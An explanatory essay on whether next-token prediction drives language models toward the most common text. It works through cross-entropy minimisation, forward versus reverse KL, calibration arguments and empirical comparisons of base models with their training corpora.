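# Whether next-token prediction pulls language models toward the most frequent text

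## The claim that language models favour common text, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Developers train these models mainly by having them predict the next word across enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. A popular explanation of why chatbot prose sounds generic is that this training teaches a model to predict the most likely next word, and a model that keeps producing the most likely next word produces the most likely text. According to this explanation, the most likely text is the most common and most average text, so the method produces bland prose whatever the training data contains.

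Several academic papers defend this argument. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) blamed the training objective as well as biased data, writing that "next-token prediction favors high-probability continuations, smoothing over outliers, and reinforcing dominant patterns". The journal version (Sourati and colleagues, 2026) says instead that the bias is "amplified through the training process itself". In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argued that the objective "rewards the prediction of next tokens that are frequent continuations in the training data", which makes stylistic innovation unlikely. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that sameness "may arise naturally" from the training objectives. The volunteer editors behind Wikipedia's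 *Signs of AI writing* explain machine prose by its tendency to "regress to the mean".

There is evidence for this claim. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a system built to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. They gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, sentences in a simple cipher. It decoded 51% of them correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for high-probability answers and 53% for low-probability ones. These results show that the probability of the answer can affect accuracy in such tasks, but they leave open whether next-word training gives common text more than its share. The popular argument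 also omits several steps between the training and the finished text.

### From training text to output

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. A large model's vocabulary typically holds between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). The context is the text that comes before a given token. For any context, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the context is "I wrote a", and a decent model gives "letter" and "book" high probabilities and "waffle" a low one.

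The context can reach a long way back. If a passage opens with people walking into a bar, the bar can still affect the likely next word much later. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* points out that a model that saw only the last few words might continue with "three course menu".

People also produce next-word distributions, which are often flatter than one might guess. *Learning to vary* (2025) lists 35 continuations of the fragment "There are now rumblings that", from a group of 39 people. The word "are" appears six times, "can" appears four times, and eleven words, including "tumble" and "suggest", appear once each. The most common answer accounts for about a sixth of the total, so a model that always gave that answer would represent the group poorly.

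Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. For each passage of training text, the model produces a next-token distribution at every position, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, whether rare or common. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Developers then put almost every commercial chatbot through post-training, which is further training on example answers, human preferences or rewards for good results.

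A next-token distribution is not yet text. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a study of copyright and generative AI, is clear on this: the model outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure selects the token. One such procedure is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so that a token with 20% comes up about one time in five. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. After "once upon a" it takes "time", and it would do so on every run. Either way, the chosen token joins the context and the process repeats. Repetition turns a next-token model into a distribution over whole texts, which is how *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) sets up the problem formally. The probability of a text $w_1,\dots,w_T$ after a context $c$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

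$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

"Next-token prediction" therefore refers to two different activities, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) observes. During training, the real text supplies each next word, so the model never has to choose one, but during generation a decoding rule has to choose. The newsletter *Humane Ingenuity* gives a version of the popular argument, saying that a model, left alone, "will select the most common word that follows the prior word". This fairly describes greedy decoding with a one-word context, but not the training or the model itself.

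The word "predict" is also ambiguous. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to distinguish estimating a distribution from giving a single best response. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A good estimate of its behaviour is 60% heads and 40% tails, but someone who must call each toss and cares only about being right should call heads every time. Pretraining is estimation, though the popular argument treats it as calling the toss. The pretraining loss, cross-entropy, is the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and it is lowest when the model's distribution matches the data.

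### What "frequent" can mean

People who say that models write "the most frequent text" may mean any of three quantities. Corpus frequency is how often a string occurs in the whole training text. Probability in context is how often a token follows a given context. The probability of a complete text is the product in the formula above.

The three can disagree about a single short sentence. Imagine that the training text contains many sentences that begin "She painted the door" and end with a colour, in these invented proportions:

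| Ending | Share of the sentences |
|---|---|
| red | 40% |
| dark green | 20% |
| dark blue | 15% |
| dark grey | 15% |
| dark brown | 10% |

The most frequent word in the corpus is presumably "the", the most common word in most collections of English, but nobody would continue the sentence with it. The most probable next word in context is "dark", at 60%, because four different endings begin with it. The most probable complete sentence ends in "red". Greedy decoding doesn't produce that sentence because it picks "dark" and then "green", and "dark green" is half as common an ending as "red".

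Evidence about one of these quantities is poor evidence about another. For example, the second half of a rare surname may be almost certain given the first half, so a model can closely follow probability in context and still write strings that hardly ever occur in the corpus.

The longer the text, the less often sampling produces the single most probable one (the mode, in statistical language). In an illustration from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the leading word has a probability of 0.45 and greedy decoding picks it at every step. Sampling ten words from such a distribution produces the mode, which is the leading word ten times in a row, with probability $0.45^{10}$, or about once in 2,900 attempts.

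The word "average" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the mean or the mode. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* describes regression to the mean as a drift toward the most statistically likely result, which is the mode. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that the mean and the mode of a distribution over texts can be far apart. If half the reviews of a film are raves and half are pans, the average verdict is lukewarm, though no reviewer wrote a lukewarm review. A model that produced lukewarm reviews would not be copying the most common text.

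In what follows, "common" means probable in context unless the sentence says otherwise.

### Inheritance and amplification

Readers notice reversion, which is output that falls back on common text where the context, or the population of writers they have in mind, would lead to something rarer. Wikipedia editors give the example of a draft that should call someone the "inventor of the first train-coupling device", but a chatbot instead calls him "a revolutionary titan of industry". They think this happens because text on the internet generally describes famous people in positive, important-sounding language.

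That explanation concerns the training data. Suppose that 30% of the short biographies of industrialists in the training text contain a phrase of this sort. If 30% of the model's biographies also contain one, the model has inherited the habit at its original rate, and the source is what people wrote and what developers collected. If 60% do, the model or something downstream of it has amplified the habit. Only amplification would show that something in the process is mode-seeking, which means that it concentrates probability on the most likely outcomes beyond their share in the data.

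The model's output has to be compared with text that follows the same kind of context, rather than with the state of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. This looks like a gross distortion when compared with real bananas, but it may accurately reflect the sentences that give a banana's colour.

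Published work often lacks this baseline. Fortier and colleagues had the base model of Llama 3.1 8B complete metaphors about time. With a bare prompt, the images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of the completions compared time to a river. The model and its training were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the context. Judging whether 87% is too high would require knowing how often "river" follows that sort of opening in the pretraining text, and they did not directly analyse the pretraining corpora. They mention a preliminary finding that frequency in the pretraining corpus alone cannot predict the convergence. This counts against corpus frequency as the explanation but does not test probability in context. Their sampling settings also cut off the least probable tokens, which would by itself raise the most common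 completion's share somewhat.

Klinge and colleagues had 101 readers compare stories by GPT-4o with matched human stories. The readers judged GPT-4o's stories kitschier 59.5% of the time, and the figure rose to 85.1% among those who took "kitsch" to mean emotionally charged writing. But GPT-4o had been through post-training, and the researchers themselves describe training on human feedback as pushing models toward mass appeal. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much of the kitsch came from next-token prediction.

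### A running example

For example, the training text might continue a certain context with A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Someone could then give a model this context 1,000 times and count how often it produces each continuation.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | about 700 | about 200 | about 100 |
| Partly mode-seeking (one possible case) | about 850 | about 120 | about 30 |
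| Fully mode-seeking | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

For the matching model, chance typically moves the count of A by about 15 in either direction, so a count of 710 would be consistent with matching, but 850 would be strong evidence against it. A is the most common output in every row, so finding that a model usually outputs A does not show which row the model fits, and neither does a single conversation. Ten tries that all give A are better evidence, since a matching model would produce such a run less than 3% of the time.

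The same numbers show why the popular argument seems right. Someone who earned a point for each correctly guessed continuation would do best by always guessing A, for about 700 points. Guessing in the proportions 70/20/10 would earn only about 540, because $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$. If training scored models on correct guesses, the mode-seeking model would score best.

An excess of A looks the same in the tally wherever it came from. It could enter at four places, in this order:

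1. The objective. The training loss might itself pay a model for giving A more than 70%.
2. Imperfect fit. The loss might favour 70/20/10 exactly, while a real model, with limited capacity and limited data, misses the target and errs on the side of A.
3. Decoding. The model might hold 70/20/10 and the selection rule might distort it. Greedy decoding turns those probabilities into the bottom row of the table.
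4. Post-training. Fine-tuning might change the distribution itself, to 95% A for instance, so that even plain sampling returns A nearly every time.

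## What the cross-entropy objective rewards

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model gives each possible next token the same probability it has in the training data, given the preceding text. A test that counted correct guesses would instead favour a model that always picks the most frequent next token.

### Where the loss is lowest

Take a single context. Let $p_i$ be the rate at which token $i$ follows it in the text, and let $q_i$ be the model's probability for token $i$. Whenever token $i$ comes next, the loss is $-\ln q_i$, so the expected loss is $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ splits it in two:

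$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The first part, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even for someone who knows the exact rates. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using $q$ when the truth is $p$. Training can reduce only the KL divergence.

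The KL is never negative. The reason is that $\ln x$ is at most $x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Over the tokens that do occur, this gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right)=\sum_i q_i-1\;\le\;0$$

and both sides reach zero only if $q_i=p_i$ for every token. The lowest loss therefore belongs to the data's own distribution and to no other.

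The full training loss averages this quantity over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state that the unique minimiser of this loss is the true conditional distribution after every context that occurs in the corpus. This result extends to whole texts through the product formula. A model at the minimum would finish "She painted the door" with "red" 40% of the time and "dark green" 20%, as in the invented table.

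The table below gives the losses for the running example in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Two rows use temperature, a setting that raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and then rescales the results to sum to 1. This sharpens the distribution if the temperature is below 1 and flattens it if the temperature is above 1. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and divides each square by the sum of the squares.

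| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Expected loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (matches the data) | 0.802 | 0 |
| 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 (temperature 2) | 0.871 | 0.069 |
| 0.907, 0.074, 0.019 (temperature 0.5) | 0.987 | 0.186 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.396 | 0.594 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | infinite | infinite |

Sharpening helps when A comes next. At temperature 0.5 the loss on A falls from 0.357 to 0.097, which lowers the average loss by 0.182 because A comes next 70% of the time. But the loss on B rises from 1.609 to 2.603 and the loss on C from 2.303 to 3.989, which together raise the average by 0.367. The model that always predicts A has the worst loss in the table, because a single B makes its loss infinite.

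The loss is fairly flat near its minimum, though. A temperature of 0.9, which raises A from 70% to 73%, adds only 0.003 nats. The algebra shows that the loss gives no bonus for favouring A, but the penalty for favouring it slightly is tiny.

### What a training step does to a common token

Training moves toward the minimum through many small adjustments, so the popular argument could still be right if those adjustments kept raising the probability of common tokens.

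For each token the model computes a raw score, the logit $z_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, $q_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. It follows that $\ln q_i = z_i - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and differentiating the expected loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

For a given context, the average gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus the token's observed rate in the training data. A training step moves each logit in the opposite direction from its gradient, so the logit rises if the model's probability is below the observed rate and falls if it is above, however common the token is.

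Suppose token A follows a given context 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 90%. When A comes next, the training step raises A's logit by an amount proportional to 0.1. When another token comes next, the step lowers A's logit by an amount proportional to 0.9. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the upward push averages 0.07 and the downward push 0.27, so training lowers A's logit on average. If the model gave A a probability of 70%, both pushes would average 0.21 and cancel. A common token does get more upward pushes than a rare one, which may be what people have in mind when they say that training reinforces dominant patterns. But as the model's probability for a token grows, each upward push gets smaller and each downward push gets larger.

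Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, reached the same conclusion through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and receives rewards. They showed that the cross-entropy gradient is equivalent to a reward of $1/q$ for producing the token that came next and zero for producing any other. In the running example, the model sharpened to temperature 0.5 receives an average reward of 0.77 for each A it produces, 2.7 for each B and 5.4 for each C. A model that matches the data receives an average of 1 for each of them, so shifting probability between tokens would not increase its reward.

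Wu and colleagues made their models' predictions more peaked by changing the objective to give a larger reward for the correct token than standard cross-entropy does. The predictions then had clearly lower entropy than under the standard objective, while perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was comparable. So a modest change to the objective can make predictions considerably sharper without visibly worsening the usual measure of fit.

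However, training changes logits only indirectly, by adjusting parameters that the model uses in every context, so a step that corrects A in one context may disturb it in another.

### Maximum likelihood is not the most likely output

Minimising cross-entropy is the same thing as maximum likelihood estimation, and the name may be where some of the confusion starts. Two different maximisations can go by that description:

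$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_n \ln q_\theta(x_n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat x=\arg\max_{x}\, q_\theta(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (its internal numbers) and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the training examples. Training works on the left-hand problem, which is to find the parameters that make a fixed set of data as probable as possible. Greedy decoding is a rough attempt at the right-hand problem of finding a fixed model's most probable output.

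Textbook treatments present maximum likelihood as a way to choose a model's parameters. LMU's teaching deck *Information Theory for Machine Learning* derives the equivalence between minimising KL and maximising likelihood with the maximum taken over $\theta$ throughout, and course notes from the University of Cambridge call maximum likelihood a standard way of "estimating parameters". The popular argument that a model produces the likeliest text because training maximises likelihood confuses choosing parameters with choosing text.

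Suppose a training set contains 1,000 continuations of the same context, of which 700 are A, 200 are B and 100 are C. Parameters that give A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% make this record more than $10^{80}$ times as probable as parameters that give the temperature-0.5 version of that distribution. Parameters that always give A make the record impossible, because 300 of its tokens are B or C.

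Specialists use the loose wording too. In the introduction to *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) writes that models learn to "predict the most probable token", which on its own would lead a reader to the popular argument. His next sentence describes the objective as learning a probability distribution over possible tokens, and his mathematics uses this description.

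### Forward and reverse KL

The KL is not symmetric, and the order of its two distributions decides which mistakes are expensive. Cross-entropy contains the forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages over what the data contain. The reverse version, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over what the model itself produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The difference appears when a model can't match its target. Suppose 49% of a film's reviews are raves, 2% are lukewarm and 49% are pans, and a very limited model must either spread its probability evenly across the three kinds or put nearly all of it on raves.

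| Shape (raves, lukewarm, pans) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.321 | 0.681 |
| Peaked: 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.238 | 0.582 |

Forward KL is lower for the flat shape. The peaked shape assigns only 2% probability to pans, which make up nearly half the data. This adds 1.567 to its forward KL, though the term for raves lowers the total. Reverse KL mainly penalizes producing text that is rare in the data. The flat shape assigns a third of its probability to lukewarm reviews, which adds 0.938 to its reverse KL. For the peaked shape, the term for pans is close to zero because it rarely produces them.

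People call forward KL mass-covering because it is lowest for models that give some probability to everything in the data, and they call reverse KL mode-seeking. When a model trained on forward KL has too little capacity to fit the data, it tends to err by writing things that few people write. In the film example, it produces lukewarm reviews at about 17 times their real rate.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* also argues that having to cover every training text forces a model to put probability on unseen texts. That doesn't follow from the loss alone, because a model that memorised its training texts and repeated them at random would cover all of them and nothing else. Models put probability on unseen texts because of limits on what they can represent, and to a small extent because softmax, as Thrampoulidis notes, never gives any token a probability of exactly zero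 while the weights are finite.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds how badly a model with low forward KL can underestimate the probability of rare text. The share of real responses to which the model gives a hundredth of their true probability or less is at most the KL divided by $(\ln 100 - 1)$. For a KL of 0.5 nats over the whole response, that is about 14%. The KL of a whole response tends to grow with its length, so the bound becomes too loose to be very useful for long texts, and much of the paper develops a better one.

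The popular argument fits reverse KL much better. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, analyzes the extreme case where the target is a mixture of non-overlapping components and the model is limited to one of them. The reverse KL of choosing a component with share $\pi$ is $-\ln\pi$. In the running example, this is 0.357 for A, 1.609 for B and 2.303 for C, so A is the best single choice. Reverse KL adds no separate penalty for leaving out B and C, whereas forward KL would be infinite for all three choices.

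Even reverse KL needs the restriction to favor putting all the probability on the most frequent option. If the model is free to give 70/20/10, its reverse KL is zero, which is lower than 0.357. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) makes the general point that forward and reverse KL have the same global optimum and, close to it, push a model in nearly the same direction. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's probabilities, and the paper treats pretraining as the special case in which the data take the place of the imitated model.

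They tested both directions of KL divergence on a toy network with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, giving it more contexts than it could fit. Under forward KL, the network always ended up more spread out than its target. Under reverse KL, it usually ended up more peaked, but it was also too spread out when there were very many contexts or the targets were very spread out. Reverse KL therefore tends to be "mode-seeking", but not in every case.

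Pretraining cannot use reverse KL, because computing it requires the true probability of whatever text the model produces, and a corpus contains only examples. Reward-based fine-tuning optimises a different objective, so these results about cross-entropy do not automatically apply to it.

### Why a local optimum is roughly calibrated

No real model reaches the global minimum of the loss, so a theorem about that minimum might not apply well to them. Part of the conclusion still holds under the weaker condition that no small, simple change to the model would lower its loss.

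Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this condition in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to argue that base models are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match observed rates. For example, if a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 20% of them.

1. Choose a threshold and collect every text to which the model gives a probability above it. Call this set $S$.
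2. Write $q(S)$ for the total probability that the model gives to $S$, and $p(S)$ for the share of real text that falls in $S$. The miscalibration is $\delta=|q(S)-p(S)|$.
3. Multiply the model's probability for every text in $S$ by a factor $s$, then rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1.
4. Apart from a constant, the loss is now $-p(S)\ln s+\ln\big(1+(s-1)\,q(S)\big)$. Its slope at $s=1$, where the model is unchanged, is $q(S)-p(S)$.

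The slope equals the miscalibration in magnitude. If a model gives its high-probability texts too much total probability, the slope is positive. Lowering their probability slightly would then reduce the loss, so the model is not at a local optimum. This bears directly on the popular argument because $S$ is defined as the set of texts to which the model assigns high probability.

In the running example, when the model is sharpened to temperature 0.5 and the threshold is one half, only A is in $S$, and the miscalibration is $0.907-0.7=0.207$. Multiplying A's probability by about 0.24 and rescaling gives 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06, and the loss drops from 0.987 to 0.816. The corrected model passes the test at this threshold but still doesn't match the data, because B's probability is too high and C's is too low.

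The main limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model can pass this check without matching the distribution of the text. A model that knew nothing of the language and gave every text the same probability would also have $\delta=0$. Their $\delta$ measures calibration at a single threshold, which they set at one over the number of plausible but wrong texts, whereas the usual measures cover all thresholds. They assume a finite set of possible texts for simplicity. When they add prompts, they apply the same factor $s$ to all of them, so overconfidence on some prompts can offset underconfidence on others. The argument also requires a model flexible enough to at least approximate the rescaling, and a training process that finds such improvements.

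They study falsehoods rather than style, and prove that a calibrated base model must make certain errors, such as inventing birthdays that it could not learn from the training data. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), observes that post-training procedures reduce falsehoods but also make models less calibrated.

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved a version of the local argument that extends beyond one threshold. It applies to predictors trained on losses that, like cross-entropy, are lowest at the true probabilities. If no smooth adjustment of the predictions can reduce the loss by much, the predictor is close to calibrated, and the converse also holds. Whether large networks meet this condition is an empirical question, and Błasiok and colleagues claim only that it is plausible for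 well-trained ones.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the idea of calibration from tokens to the meaning of whole answers, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of its favourite answer until the total is 60% would lower its loss by about 0.02 nats per question. They proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assumed, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining makes the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment at the level of meaning is easy to learn only if the model can estimate how its answers will be distributed before it produces the first word. That is plausible for questions about capital cities but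 much less so for long calculations, so the prediction of calibration doesn't extend to answers that the model reaches by reasoning step by step.

Zucchet and Linderman ask what happens if the simple change is a change of temperature. Multiplying every logit by $s$ is the same as setting the temperature to $1/s$, and a standard language model can do this by scaling its last layer of weights. From the gradient above, the slope of the loss at $s=1$ is the average of $\sum_i z_i(q_i-p_i)$ over contexts. Setting it to zero and substituting $\ln q_i=z_i-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$ gives, on average over the training contexts,

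$$H(q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

At a local optimum, the model's entropy exceeds the entropy of the data by the amount of misfit that remains. A model that has converged without matching its data therefore spreads probability too widely on average, which is the opposite of what the popular argument predicts. Because the equation holds only on average, predictions can still be too concentrated in some contexts if they are spread out enough in others to compensate. The equation also applies only to the training data and to models trained to convergence, and developers often stop training earlier.

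### Limits of the derivation

The distribution $p$ in the derivation is the true rate at which tokens follow a context, but a training set contains only counts. If a context occurs once, it has one recorded continuation, and the training loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 1. Rare continuations can also be missing from the training set. Chen and colleagues give the example of an outcome with two possible values, the rarer of which doesn't appear in the sample. Maximum likelihood gives that value a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence from the true distribution infinite. Contexts that never occur in training don't enter the loss, so a model's predictions for them depend on how it generalises.

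Capacity can also limit how closely a model matches the data, because models usually summarise a context in far fewer numbers than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Saunshi and colleagues show that with fixed token representations, the best such model matches the data on certain weighted combinations of the token probabilities but may get the individual probabilities wrong.

The loss also weights each context by its frequency. This makes no difference with unlimited capacity, because a model can bring the KL to zero in every context, but it can matter a great deal when capacity is limited. Suppose one context occurs 99 times as often as another. The common one continues with A, B and C 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and the rare one 10, 20 and 70 percent. A model that predicts 70/20/10 after both contexts produces A seven times too often after the rare one, but this adds only 0.012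 nats to its average loss. Sharpening its predictions after the common context to temperature 0.5 would add about 0.184 nats, roughly sixteen times as much. A model with limited capacity can therefore keep its loss low by fitting frequent contexts closely and treating rare contexts as if they were the frequent ones.

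## How closely base models match their training text

Real models never reach the exact minimum of the loss, so we have to measure how far they depart from the data and in which direction. Researchers have used two kinds of test. A calibration test checks, for example, whether about 20% of the tokens or answers to which a model gave a probability of 20% were right. A comparison with counts finds every occurrence of a context in the training corpus and compares the tokens that follow it with the model's next-token distribution.

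### Calibration

A mode-seeking model would fail a calibration test because it would be overconfident. In the running example, A's probability is too high by 21 percentage points at temperature 0.5 and by about 3 points at temperature 0.9.

Much of the early evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token, such as "B", so the model's next-token distribution is also its distribution over answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) both reported good calibration for pretrained models. Nakkiran and colleagues cite the first paper for the finding that calibration on such questions can improve with model size, and both for the finding that fine-tuning on human feedback often damages it.

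Multiple-choice questions are an unusual kind of text, though. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested next-token calibration on ordinary web pages. They used 96 texts from an August 2026 crawl, to reduce overlap with the models' training data, and recorded roughly 90,000 predictions per model. They sorted the predictions into 15 bins by the probability of the model's top token. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the top token's mean probability in each bin and how often that token came next, with fuller bins given more weight.

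| Base models | Parameters | Expected calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (10 models) | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.44 to 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 models) | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.57 to 1.33 |
| Qwen3, dense (5 models) | 0.6 to 14 billion | 0.63 to 0.91 |

These errors are small. In the running example, a temperature of 0.95 would produce a gap of about 1.6 points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter model's error was about 0.8 points lower than the smallest model's, but there was no clear difference between the 14-billion and 72-billion models.

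Expected calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but another of their tests bears more directly on mode-seeking. For each of 45 open base models, they searched for the single temperature that most improved its predictions, then measured the improvement on texts they had not used in the search. If pretraining had left the models too sharp overall, a temperature above 1 would have noticeably lowered their loss. The largest improvement was less than 0.05% of the loss. In the running example, correcting a model at temperature 0.96, which gives A about 71% instead of 70%, would produce an improvement of that size.

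A single temperature could still miss errors that cancel out, such as when some predictions are too sharp and others not sharp enough. More flexible corrections, including a small neural network that took the model's whole next-token distribution as input, lowered the loss by at most 0.34%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the calibration error could be larger than this, because a better correction might exist.

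Nakkiran and colleagues tested whole answers instead of tokens. They gave each model five worked examples and then a question, sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, and grouped the answers by meaning. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 experiments with base and fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as large ones.

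Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems, whereas a mode-seeking model would have become overconfident. On one set of school problems, the most common of the 50 answers sampled for each problem was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

Minimising a loss does not guarantee good calibration, since image classifiers trained this way are sometimes severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of image classifiers care mostly about the error rate and often continue after the loss has started to rise. So the good calibration of base models depends on training practice as well as on the objective.

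Base models are not always well calibrated. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the calibration error of three base models on exam questions from a multilingual benchmark. In one language, the error was 4.4 points for Mistral-7B and 5.6 for Gemma2-2B, but 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama answered only 14% of the questions correctly, and its predictions had much lower entropy than those of the other two, so it was probably overconfident. Mode-seeking would look like this, though the model could hardly answer these questions.

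Question-answering tests also score answers against the facts instead of the training text. The two can differ, as with the green bananas that Wagner and Abend mention. The web-text measurements avoid this problem because they score the model on the token the writer used.

A model can be calibrated without matching the data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the corpus. Good calibration therefore doesn't rule out reversion, and a stricter test requires checking predictions in individual contexts.

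### Comparisons with the corpus

*Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) trained several small models on English Wikipedia, sampled a million texts from each, and compared them with a million Wikipedia texts held back from training. For its main transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), no word's share of the text differed from its share in the Wikipedia texts by more than 0.7 percentage points. The proportion of very common words, such as "that" and "so", also had nearly the same distribution across texts. Under plain sampling, the cumulative distributions for the model and Wikipedia were never more than 2.3 points apart, but the gap reached 32 points under a decoding method that keeps only high-probability sequences.

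This is evidence against the idea that the models themselves overproduce common words. But it concerns how often each word appears across the whole corpus, and a program that drew words at random according to their frequency would also match those rates.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) takes context into account by correlating models' log probabilities for words with log probabilities estimated from the training corpus, using sequences of one to five words. However, correlation is a poor way to detect mode-seeking, because sharpening a distribution only multiplies all its log probabilities by the same number and shifts them by a constant. Within any one context, the sharpened distribution therefore correlates perfectly with the original, so detecting mode-seeking requires comparing the probabilities themselves.

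Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, made this comparison. The empirical next-token distribution of a context $c$ is the set of rates at which tokens follow it in the training corpus:

$$p_{\text{emp}}(x\mid c)=\frac{\text{number of times } c \text{ occurs followed by } x}{\text{number of times } c \text{ occurs}}$$

These are the rates at which the training loss is lowest.

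Reading the whole corpus for every context would take far too long, so Izzo used a suffix array, which lists all the positions in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins at each one. All occurrences of a string are next to each other in this list, so a program can count them by locating the first and the last.

He tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of research models from 2023. Its developers published the training corpus (the Pile), the order in which the models were trained on it, and copies of the models from many stages of training.

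A random sample of contexts would have been almost useless, because about 99% of them would have had only one recorded continuation. Pythia reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time, and a string of more than about 20 tokens rarely occurs twice. Izzo instead grouped contexts by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by frequency, from one occurrence to more than a million. He then drew similar numbers from each group where there were enough, for a total of 83,963 contexts. His percentages therefore describe this stratified sample and not ordinary text.

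He measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. In the running example, the distance from the data is 0.21 at temperature 0.5 and 0.18 at temperature 2. It measures the size of an error but not whether the model is too sharp or too flat.

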